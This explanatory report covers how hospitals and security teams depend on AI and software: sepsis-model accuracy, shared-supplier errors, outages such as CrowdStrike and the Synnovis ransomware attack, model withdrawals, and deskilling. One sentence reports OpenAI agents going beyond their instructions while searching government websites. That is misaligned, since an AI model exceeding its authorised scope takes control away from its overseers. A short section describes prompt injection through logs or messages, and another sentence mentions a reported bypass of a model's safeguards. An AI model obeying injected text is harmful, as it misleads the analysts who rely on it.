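Epic's sepsis prediction model had a sensitivity of 33%, so it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, and its positive predictive value was 12%, or about seven false alarms for every true one. The alert threshold was within Epic's suggested range, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short*.

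Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said the model learned to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". The Michigan researchers instead defined sepsis by criteria closer to official ones and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted.

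The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. An evaluation that included such scores would credit the software with detecting what the doctor had already suspected. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to patients or hospitals.

The model may never have worked well at Michigan, so this was not necessarily drift. Doctors recognised many cases without an alert, so the 1,709 patients did not necessarily all go untreated. But the alerts added little in the test, as the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, 7% of all those with sepsis.

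In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune with their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Range across four health systems | First version | Second version |
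|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better in all four systems, but most of its alerts were still false. The threshold needed for 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

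These results may be too favourable. The second version was already alerting staff during the study, and the researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Alerts could have prompted some of those orders, and the count left out patients with untreated sepsis. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the second version was introduced, which suggests any distortion from the alerts was small.

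A test in three Boston-area hospitals avoided that distortion because staff could not see the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 based on each patient's highest score, similar to the results from the four health systems. But the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse who receives an alert wants to know whether that alert is right. When the researchers assessed hour by hour how well the scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hospitals used a version without local tuning, and tuning might have improved the results.

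### When an opponent chooses the errors

A new scanner makes software miss cancers by accident, but an attacker deliberately looks for the software's mistakes. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the attacks in a test, none of which was designed to defeat it. It will miss about one in a hundred future attacks if they resemble those in the test. But an attacker who learns which activity the detector overlooks can use only that activity, and the detector may then miss every attempt.

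Attackers can mislead security software because they produce part of the data it reads. An intrusion log records the intruder's actions, and a phishing message contains whatever its sender wrote. If a security operations center (SOC) trains a detector on past activity, an attacker may also be able to influence what it learns to treat as normal. Text in a log or message can also contain instructions that an LLM follows as if they came from the analyst, a technique called *prompt injection*.

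An analyst who examines the raw records may notice that they contradict the software's classification of an alert. If the analyst reads only the LLM's summary, which the attacker may have influenced, the fact that they agree with the classification is particularly poor evidence that the alert is harmless.

The evidence comes mostly from tests of models, not from attacks on working hospitals or security operations centers. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite studies in which prompt injection and invented clinical facts substantially altered the output of medical AI, but they stress that such studies do not show how often patients are harmed. It is even harder to establish how often attackers deceive security products in practice, because a successful deception may leave no trace except a closed alert.

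An attack that works against one customer of a security product may also work against the others if they run the same version with similar settings. An attacker who had to deceive a different analyst at each company could not count on the same trick working every time.

### Why a common supplier makes errors simultaneous

Accidental errors can spread in the same way. Suppose 20 hospitals each have a 5% chance of overlooking a certain kind of tumour. If their radiologists work independently, on average one hospital will overlook it. There is a 64% chance that at least one will, but almost no chance that all 20 will. If all 20 rely on the same software instead, there is a 5% chance that it cannot recognise this tumour and every hospital overlooks it, and a 95% chance that none does.

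The average number of hospitals that overlook the tumour is one in both cases, but shared errors are harder to discover. Somebody may ask why if one hospital out of 20 finds fewer tumours than the rest, but comparing hospitals does not reveal the error when all 20 find too few. A patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital then gets the same wrong answer.

Researchers call this dependence on one model *algorithmic monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared model can leave everyone worse off than less consistent but independent judges, even when it looks like the best choice for each user. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how much independence copies of one model lose when they answer forecasting questions. A standard formula gives the number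 of independent forecasters that *n* correlated ones are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between the copies' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The measured correlation was about 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. This result comes from forecasting, and the correlation may differ in medicine or security.

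Human errors are not fully independent either, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and some tumours are difficult for everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that estimates of excess agreement between models depend on what the researcher assumes independent models would do, and can almost disappear under a different assumption. Two models may agree on easy cases without sharing the same faults. The same software can also make different errors in different places, as happened with the Swiss clinics' three makes of machine.

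A shared supplier can also correct an error for all its customers with one update, but someone must first find the error, and each customer must then install the update. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that 731 hospitals used the second version of Epic's sepsis model in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

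## Outages, withdrawals and whether staff can take over

An update from a shared supplier can put the same error into every customer's software or stop the software from working. If it stops working, staff have to do its work at short notice, sometimes without the computers they need.

### How an assisting system disappears

Software can stop because of a fault in its own code or because something it depends on has failed. A radiology program needs a scanner, an archive that delivers the images and a patient record that receives the result. If the program runs in the cloud, it also needs the hospital's internet connection and another company's computers. Suppose a program depends on four such parts, each of which works 99.9% of the time and fails independently. Each part would be down for about nine hours a year, but the program would be down for about 35, because any of the four can stop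 it.

Attackers cause other outages. *Ransomware* encrypts an organisation's files, making them unusable until the organisation pays or rebuilds its systems, and staff often disconnect healthy computers to keep it from spreading. A security operations centre (SOC) could therefore lose its detection software during the attack it has to investigate.

Staff can also lose an AI system that is working properly. The company that provides the model can suspend it, restrict what it will do or replace it with a newer one, and a government can order the company or its customers to stop providing or using it. Technicians who can repair a hospital's server cannot restore a withdrawn model. They can switch to another model, but it may make different errors.

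Most documented harm to patients from system failures comes from ordinary IT, such as laboratory systems, patient records and office computers, partly because hospitals depend on these most. A hospital can still treat patients without AI that marks possible abnormalities on scans, but it cannot treat many of them safely without blood tests.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches each computer for signs of an attack and can block one. Part of Falcon runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where it can observe almost everything the computer does. An error there can crash the whole computer, not just one program.

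CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. The company tested new versions of the program, including its AI models, extensively and released them gradually, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small sets of detection rules so that Falcon could respond quickly to new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike put these rules through fewer checks and did not release them gradually.

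The fault dated from February 2024, when a new version of Falcon added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this feature listed 21 values for the rules to check, but the program supplied only 20. The first rules accepted anything as the 21st value, so Falcon never tried to read it. The feature passed a stress test on 5 March, and the four rules CrowdStrike released by 24 April all worked.

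On 19 July at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st position. CrowdStrike's automated checker had approved that rule on the assumption that Falcon supplied 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon applied the rule, it tried to read a 21st value from memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty rule after 78 minutes. By then the rule had sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a cycle of crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The withdrawal protected computers that had been switched off or offline, but those that crashed whenever they started could not easily download a correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97%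 of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

The company had released the rule because the March test had gone well, earlier rules had worked and it trusted its automated checker. Its engineers were much like a doctor who stops searching because the software has always been right. The four earlier successes were no evidence that the 21st value would work, because none of those rules had used it.

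A gradual release would have limited the damage even though the tests and the checker had missed the fault, because CrowdStrike could have stopped after the first small group of computers crashed. The company has since introduced staged releases for its rules and given customers more control over when they receive them. It also changed Falcon so that the software cannot read past the end of the list.

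CrowdStrike points out that the faulty rule was separate from Falcon's AI. The crash came from an ordinary programming error in a product that also contains AI, and it would have stopped any other AI software running on the same computers.

### What hospitals lost

American hospitals responded to the outage mainly by providing less care. Advisory Board (2024) reports that Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, stayed open but cancelled all its scheduled non-urgent operations, procedures and visits. Cone Health in North Carolina also cancelled many. One doctor could not open patients' electronic records, check their past prescriptions for controlled drugs or send new prescriptions to pharmacies, so he and his staff wrote everything on paper. At the health system RWJBarnabas, the outage also disrupted a telephone system, which staff would normally use to work around a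 computer failure.

A study in *JAMA Network Open* estimated that 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) had at least one service disruption in the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July (Fierce Healthcare, *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*, 2025). The researchers regularly checked from outside whether hospitals' internet-connected systems responded, and counted those that stopped responding that day.

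The researchers found 1,098 disrupted services. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including image viewers, portals where staff look up patient data and sites where patients book appointments. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as email and staff rotas, and 58 supported research. The rest were irrelevant to ongoing services or impossible to classify. Many services returned within six hours, but 43 were down for more than two days.

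CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" because the researchers had not asked the hospitals whether they used Windows or CrowdStrike, or whether the systems that did not respond were actually down. This is a good reason to treat 759 as an estimate, and the researchers acknowledge that a system may fail to respond for other reasons. But the method could also have missed disruptions, because it covered only hospitals that used Epic's patient records and had a suitable public connection, and it had difficulty detecting services in the cloud or behind a firewall. Several health systems also confirmed at the time that some of their systems had gone down. The study did not measure how the disruptions affected patients, including how many treatments they delayed or whether anyone was harmed.

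### A ransomware attack on London's blood tests

The effects on patients are better documented for the attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratories for the National Health Service (NHS) in south-east London. The criminal group Qilin attacked the company with ransomware on 3 June 2024. Many family doctors could not order blood tests, and hospitals had to wait much longer for results.

By 22 September, the two worst-affected hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to unvalidated figures in NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). Services were close to normal by then, 16 weeks after the attack, but Synnovis had still not restored its blood transfusion systems, and the NHS was still urgently asking for type O blood donors. Hospitals can give type O to most patients without first matching their blood type, so they use more of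 it when matching is slow.

One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. The hospital's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) describes this as the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

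Staff also reported other patients harmed by the attack. Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025) gives two early counts, and the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) gives a later count from the *Health Service Journal*.

| Count | Severe harm | Moderate harm | Low harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local NHS board, November 2024 | 0 | 5 | 114 |
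| NHS data obtained by Bloomberg, January 2025 | 2 | 11 | More than 120 |
| *Health Service Journal* | 1 | 14 | About 155 |

The counts may cover different areas and stages of review, so they do not show whether the number of severe cases rose or fell. They also depend on staff recognising that a delay caused harm. A patient whose cancer was diagnosed two months late because of a delayed blood test might never be counted.

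The doctors could still interpret blood tests, but they lacked laboratories that could analyse enough samples. The NHS maintained planned operations and transplants partly with help from other organisations. A fallback therefore needs equipment as well as skilled people.

### Outages of clinical AI

Few public accounts describe clinical AI going down by itself in 2025 and 2026. In one, the Mayo Clinic algorithm stopped receiving brain scans, and the account gives no estimate of harm to patients.

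This scarcity is only weak evidence that such outages are rare or harmless. If a sepsis model stops, the hospital does not cancel appointments or announce an emergency. If doctors then recognise a patient's sepsis three hours late, the case looks like any other late diagnosis, particularly if nobody compares the patient's record with the time of the outage. The loss of a laboratory is much easier to see. AI outages should also become easier to see as software does more of the work instead of only advising on it, because the work will pile up when the software stops.

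### When a company or government withdraws a model

Three times in 2026, access to a large language model (LLM) ended, or seemed about to end, without a technical fault. The best documented effect on a health organisation came from a political dispute. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using products from the AI company Anthropic, which had sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

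The US Department of Health and Human Services cut off its employees' access to Claude on Monday 2 March, the same day the State and Treasury departments moved to stop using it, Satter and Rozen reported for Reuters. An internal email had warned staff the previous Friday, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*. But an agency leader told The Hill that thousands of employees had only a few hours to save their conversations and coding projects.

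The department includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had encouraged its reviewers to use AI to assess new medical products. An anonymous FDA employee said in NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* that the agency had spent a year training reviewers to use it and that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The employee considered Claude far better than the alternatives for analysing scientific studies.

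This is one person's opinion, and reviewers could still use ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The employee could also reach Claude for a time through Elsa, the FDA's own AI platform, which was moving to Gemini. Fierce Biotech asked how the ban would affect the FDA's work but had received no answer when it published, so it is unclear whether the change delayed any decision about a drug or device.

The Pentagon got six months to phase out Anthropic's technology because it was already embedded in military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety*. An employee who uses an LLM in a separate window can switch to another LLM the next day, though their prompts may work less well. An organisation that has built a model into its other systems must connect and test a replacement before it can switch.

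Anthropic's security customers had no such notice in June. The company released two closely related models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was only for selected partners who used it to defend computer systems. On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

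The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards so that it would identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. On 26 June the government allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, more than 100 of them according to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026), which cites the news site Semafor. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

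Some security teams lost Mythos 5, a tool made for their work, but no other effects are known. They had used it for only three days, hardly long enough to come to depend on it, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that all its other models remained available. Neither of the company's posts mentions an attack that succeeded because a defender lacked Mythos 5, or a hospital that lost a clinical service. The European Union's cybersecurity agency did not yet have access and was still discussing it when the order came, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*.

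Fable 5 also came back with tighter restrictions. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. The filters also deliberately block ambiguous requests, such as those to find security vulnerabilities, which could come from an attacker or a defender. A security analyst could therefore lose the model's help with one kind of task while it works normally for everything else.

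OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was different because it concerned models still in development. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company stopped training its latest models after its AI agents went beyond their instructions while searching government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Pausing training does not by itself switch off existing models, and Condon's report names no health or security customer that lost a service. A hospital that had planned its staffing around the next model might have to wait for it, but would still have its existing staff and software.

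### What taking over involves

Before staff can take over, they have to notice that the system has stopped. A SOC that receives 3,000 alerts a day gets one about every 29 seconds, so analysts would notice a break within minutes. A failure is harder to notice on a ward where a sepsis model raises an average of one alert per eight-hour shift. If alerts arrive independently, 37% of shifts and about 5% of whole days pass without one even when the model is working. A nurse would therefore have no reason to suspect a failure on a quiet night unless the system separately showed whether it was running.

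Staff who take over after an outage must find out what the software was doing when it stopped. Bainbridge, the psychologist who described the ironies of automation, noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Staff don't have that time after an outage. A security analyst needs to know which accounts the software has locked, which computers it has cut off from the network and which alerts it closed in the past hour. Someone whose automatic insulin pump fails needs to know how much insulin it has recently delivered before choosing the next dose. If that information exists only inside the failed system, the person must reconstruct it or act without it.

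The instructions for working without the software may also be on a network that is down. A hospital that reverts to paper needs printed forms, a way to identify patients, and a pharmacy and laboratory that accept handwritten requests. Staff who joined after the hospital went digital may never have used any of these. The health department employees who had a few hours to save their work faced a similar problem, because the prompts and code they had stored in Claude were part of how they did their jobs.

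Even when staff know what has happened and what to do, there may be too few of them to do it. Some may also have lost the skill or never learned it, which would make them slower or less accurate. Regular drills can reveal missing forms and forgotten passwords, but they cannot add staff. Much of this account draws on evidence from industrial control and ordinary IT failures, because there is little direct evidence on how clinicians or analysts take over from AI.

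### How much work comes back

The number of people needed depends on how much of the work the software did. Suppose software handles a share *s* of the work, and the organisation employs only enough people for the rest, a share of 1 − *s*. If the software stops, those people face all of the work. Their load grows by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *s*)

A security operations center that receives 3,000 alerts a day might let software handle 90% of them and employ only enough analysts for the other 300. During an outage, those analysts would have to handle all 3,000.

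| Share of work the software handles | Normal load, out of 3,000 alerts | Load during an outage, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | No change |
| 50% | 1,500 | 2 times |
| 75% | 750 | 4 times |
| 90% | 300 | 10 times |
| 95% | 150 | 20 times |
| 99% | 30 | 100 times |

The factor rises faster as the software takes over more of the work. When a SOC increases automation from 90% to 95%, its analysts handle only 150 fewer alerts a day. If it then halves the team, each remaining analyst has twice as many alerts to handle during an outage.

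Software that only advises, such as computer-aided detection (CADe) in colonoscopy, belongs in the first row. The doctor already performs the whole examination, so an outage adds no work. The doctor may find fewer adenomas without the software, but the patient can still have the colonoscopy that day.

The share *s* should measure the time people would need, which can differ greatly from the share of alerts. Suppose the 2,700 alerts that the software handles are simple ones that an analyst could close in 5 minutes, while the other 300 take 45 minutes each. Each group then takes 225 hours of work, so *s* is 0.5 and losing the software only doubles the load. Doubling is the best case, because without the software analysts have to open the alerts to learn which ones are simple, and some that look simple will turn out not to be.

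The formula also assumes that staff are fully occupied beforehand and work as fast as ever. If they are normally busy for a share *u* of their time, and lack of practice makes each task take *k* times as long, the load compared with their capacity is:

*ku* / (1 − *s*)

If software handling 90% of the work fails, a team that was busy 80% of the time would face 8 times the work it can handle, compared with 10 times for a team that was fully busy. If the first team's analysts are out of practice and need 25% longer per alert, its load also rises to 10 times capacity. In this example, spare time and practice matter much less than the share of work the team had handed over.

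In an eight-hour outage, this SOC would receive 1,000 alerts, and its fully occupied analysts could handle about 100. Once the software was back, it could quickly clear 810 of the remaining 900, leaving the analysts 90, nearly a full extra shift's work. The delay is more dangerous than the extra work. Hospitals postponed operations during the CrowdStrike outage, but a SOC cannot postpone an intrusion, and an intruder who enters during the first hour has seven more to copy or encrypt files. The analysts can reduce this risk by starting with the alerts that simple severity rules rank highest, if those rules still work during the outage.

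### Reading mammograms without the software

In the AI-supported group of the Swedish MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist and only the riskiest to two, instead of all going to two. This reduced the number of readings by 44%.

With *s* at 0.44, the formula gives a factor of about 1.8. A hypothetical clinic that screens 1,000 women a week would need 2,000 readings without AI, two per examination, and about 1,120 with it. If the clinic employs only enough radiologists for 1,120 readings and the software fails, they would have to work more than 14 hours a day instead of 8 to complete all 2,000.

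The trial did not test such a clinic. It counted readings, and examinations that the software rates as risky may take longer to read than others, so the saving in time may be smaller than 44%. A hospital may also keep all its radiologists and use the time saved for other patients. It could then move the radiologists back to screening during an outage, but the other patients would have to wait.

The clinic could instead have one radiologist read each examination. That takes 1,000 readings and leaves staff time for 120 second readings. The total would be about the same as on a normal day with AI. But the radiologists would have no AI to mark suspicious areas, and they would have to judge for themselves which 120 women most need a second reader.

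The clinic could also keep two readers for each examination and make some women wait. Delay is usually safer in screening than in emergency care, because most women screened do not have cancer and a short wait seldom matters much. Suppose the clinic has 10% more capacity than it normally needs, or 1,232 readings a week. In a one-week outage it could read the examinations of 616 women twice, and 384 women would wait. Once the software returned, their examinations would need about 430 readings. With 112 spare readings a week, the clinic would catch up in about four weeks. A clinic with no spare capacity would never catch up without overtime or outside help.

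A longer outage makes waiting impractical. If the software were unavailable for 16 weeks, as long as the London laboratories took to return to near-normal service, more than 6,100 women would be waiting and the clinic would need over a year to clear the backlog. The clinic would probably switch to single reading well before then, and the number of cancers it missed would depend on how well one radiologist can read a mammogram without help.

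## When losing a skill matters

A clinic that wants its radiologists to stay good at reading mammograms without software has to give them time to practise, which they could otherwise spend on patients. The practice is worthwhile only if the skill is still useful, and doctors disagree about when it is.

### Obsolete skills and machines that need supervision

Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, asks whether the loss of skill matters at all. In *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Rosenbluth's news article about the Polish colonoscopy study, Wachter gives an example of a loss he considers harmless. Doctors in the eighteenth century examined patients' hearts and lungs without a stethoscope, which many doctors today would struggle to do.

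*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) gives a more recent example from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio. He once worried that younger surgeons trained in robotic surgery and laparoscopy, in which surgeons operate through small cuts with a camera, would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to 20 years later, he said, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. This is one surgeon's recollection, and it leaves out how patients with complications fared in the meantime.

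Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital in London, thinks AI is different because its accuracy can drift, so people will have to supervise it for a long time. He told Rosenbluth that even new ceiling lights could make its results completely wrong, and asked how he would detect such errors if he had lost his skills. Computer-aided detection (CADe) also suggests an interpretation, whereas a stethoscope leaves that to the doctor.

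### Which skill each argument concerns

Eric Poon of Duke Health, speaking at the same event as Chehade, asked which skills clinicians need to retain. The answer depends on whether they need to do the task unaided, judge the software's output or use a backup procedure when the software stops working.

| Argument | Skill it concerns | When doctors could let the skill go |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter's stethoscope | Doing the task the old way | The new tool is available wherever they work |
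| Chehade's open surgery | Running the fallback | Newer technology handles the emergencies |
| Ahmad's supervision | Judging the output | Someone or something else finds the errors |

A skill that is no longer needed to do a task can still be needed to check it, so Wachter and Chehade do not answer Ahmad. How much of the skill the check requires depends on the error. If CADe draws a box around healthy tissue during a colonoscopy, the doctor only has to recognise that the tissue is healthy. But to find a growth that CADe missed, the doctor has to search the bowel, which is the original task.

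However, Ahmad's argument does not require every doctor to keep the full skill. A hospital could detect a fall in accuracy by having a few skilled readers examine a sample of cases without the software. More doctors would need the skill during an outage, since a few experts cannot do everyone's work.

Wachter also sees a danger while only some hospitals have AI, because a doctor who has come to depend on it may move to a hospital without it. Wachter doubts that doctors would notice their own decline, so the new employer might not learn of it from them.

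### How much unaided work tips the balance

Even a real loss of skill may be worth accepting if doctors seldom work without the software. Suppose CADe raises the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by *G* percentage points when it is on, and exposure to it lowers the ADR by *L* points when it is off. Both changes are measured from the ADR before CADe arrived. If doctors perform a share *u* of colonoscopies without it, the average change is:

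(1 − *u*)*G* − *uL*

This is positive as long as:

*u* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

For illustration, suppose CADe raises detection by 4.2 points, as at the veterans' facilities that received it, and unaided detection falls by 6.0 points, as among the Polish doctors. The loss then outweighs the gain if more than 4.2 / 10.2, or 41%, of colonoscopies are unaided. If 200 of 1,000 colonoscopies were unaided, doctors would find adenomas in about 34 more patients with CADe and in 12 fewer without it, a net gain of about 22. If 500 were unaided, they would find adenomas in 21 more patients with CADe and in 30 fewer without it, a net loss of 9.

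According to GI & Hepatology News, about three-quarters of the doctors surveyed in the veterans' study said they used CADe in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies. These doctors would therefore do fewer than 20% of those colonoscopies without it, which is well below the limit.

But the 41% is hypothetical, because the two studies used different products in different health systems, and the veterans' doctors started with a much higher ADR. The veterans' study also measured the effect of making CADe available, so its 4.2-point gain is an average over colonoscopies done with and without it. That average already includes any loss in the unaided colonoscopies, so the formula may count the loss twice. If doctors there left CADe off in 20% of colonoscopies and lost 6 points in those, CADe must have added 6.75 points in the rest, and the limit would be 53%.

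The Polish data alone show no gain to offset the loss, because the ADR was lower after CADe arrived even in colonoscopies that used it. Budzyń and colleagues give an adjusted odds ratio of 0.80 for this fall (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.02), so it could be due to chance. Across aided and unaided colonoscopies, doctors found adenomas in 331 of 1,382 patients (24.0%) after CADe arrived, compared with 28.4% before. If the patients were comparable, detection got worse overall, and it would have done so whatever share of colonoscopies was unaided.

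The limit changes considerably with other plausible values. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which the ADR was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8.0 percentage points. The table combines each gain with the loss found in Poland and with both ends of that loss's confidence interval.

| Loss without CADe | Limit if the gain is 4.2 points | Limit if the gain is 8.0 points |
|---|---|---|
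| 1.6 points | 72% | 83% |
| 6.0 points | 41% | 57% |
| 10.5 points | 29% | 43% |

If using CADe causes no loss of skill, as the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues suggests, any gain from it is worth having, no matter how often doctors work without it. But CADe did not help the experienced doctors in that trial. It did not help at Zhou's hospital either, where the ADR was 40.1% with CADe and 41.8% without it. The endoscopy unit there stopped using it.

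The formula also treats *L* as fixed, although doctors who seldom work unaided get less practice and may lose more skill. Suppose the veterans' doctors became unable to find any adenomas without CADe, making *L* equal to their entire original ADR of 50.7 points. The average ADR would still improve if fewer than about 8% of colonoscopies were unaided, or roughly 28 days' worth a year. On those days, every patient with an adenoma would go home with a falsely reassuring result. A hospital that judged the software only by the average ADR would accept this, even though it could postpone those colonoscopies until CADe was available.

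The average also doesn't show which patients are worse off. If a doctor moves to a hospital without CADe, patients there suffer any loss of skill and get none of the benefit. A higher ADR also doesn't guarantee fewer cancers. Zhou notes that the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on CADe in 2025 because the evidence on long-term outcomes was so uncertain.

### When AI does better without the doctor

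A more radical argument for letting a skill go is that the software would do better alone. An early example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial in which GPT-4 working alone outscored physicians but did not help those who used it. Its lead of 16 percentage points over physicians without access to it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30) came from an exploratory comparison with only three runs of the model. The researchers had also refined their prompt, whereas 29 of the 50 physicians had rarely or never used ChatGPT.

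In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave the same six written cases to 70 other physicians. This time GPT-4 followed instructions to analyse each case itself, compare its answer with the physician's and point out disagreements. One group saw GPT-4's analysis before answering, and the other answered first.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
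| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI alone did not score significantly better than the physicians who used it. Better collaboration therefore removed most of the gap, but the physicians still did not measurably improve on the AI's score. When physicians answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

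Physicians can also make an AI's opinion less independent by giving it their own diagnoses first. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's answer contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had been given them, compared with 3% when it had not. An AI's agreement is therefore weak confirmation if it already had the physician's answer.

Both trials used written cases in which someone had already questioned and examined the patient and chosen the tests, so the trials do not show that an AI could replace the physician at the bedside. Everett's trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025, and newer models may widen the AI's lead. According to Tanner, a Harvard-led study published in 2026 found that OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency triage and other tasks.

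In *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, physicians did substantially better with an AI model's help, but not as well as the model alone. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI were, on average, less accurate than the better of the two alone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can help clinicians, but that the two together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

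An essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 argues from such results that where AI is consistently better than people, human attempts to correct it are likely to make care worse, according to Medical Economics. This contradicts the American College of Physicians' position that AI should support physicians' judgement without displacing it, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) explains. The essay's argument applies only where researchers have established that the AI is consistently better, and the AI could lose that advantage with a new scanner or a different group of patients.

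*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* claims that people and AI together outperform either alone. But its examples from colonoscopy and mammography compare doctors with and without AI, so they show that AI helps doctors, not that the two together outperform AI alone.

### Four zones

Whether a human check adds value depends on which cases the clinician and the AI each get right. Every case falls into one of four zones: both are right, only the clinician is right, only the AI is right, or both are wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons.

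When a clinician and an AI disagree, the result depends on which answer the clinician chooses. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured these choices in 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with an LLM. The physicians adopted the LLM's answer 64.3% of the time when only the LLM was right, and kept their own 64.6% of the time when only they were right.

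The table applies these rates to three invented sets of 1,000 cases. It assumes that clinicians keep their answer when the AI agrees, and that they never reach the right answer when both they and the AI are wrong at first.

| | Same errors | Different errors | Much better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 800 | 700 | 780 |
| Only the clinician right | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Only the AI right | 0 | 100 | 160 |
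| Both wrong | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Clinician alone, correct | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| AI alone, correct | 800 | 800 | 940 |
| Clinician using AI, correct | 800 | 829 | 896 |

If a clinician and an AI make the same errors, neither can correct the other. If they are equally accurate but make different errors, the clinician using the AI is more accurate than either alone. If the AI is much more accurate, the clinician does much better with it than without it, but still worse than the AI alone, because the clinician rejects 57 of its right answers while correcting 13 of its wrong ones. At these rates, the clinician using the AI outperforms both only if neither is the only one to be right more than about 1.8 times as often as the other.

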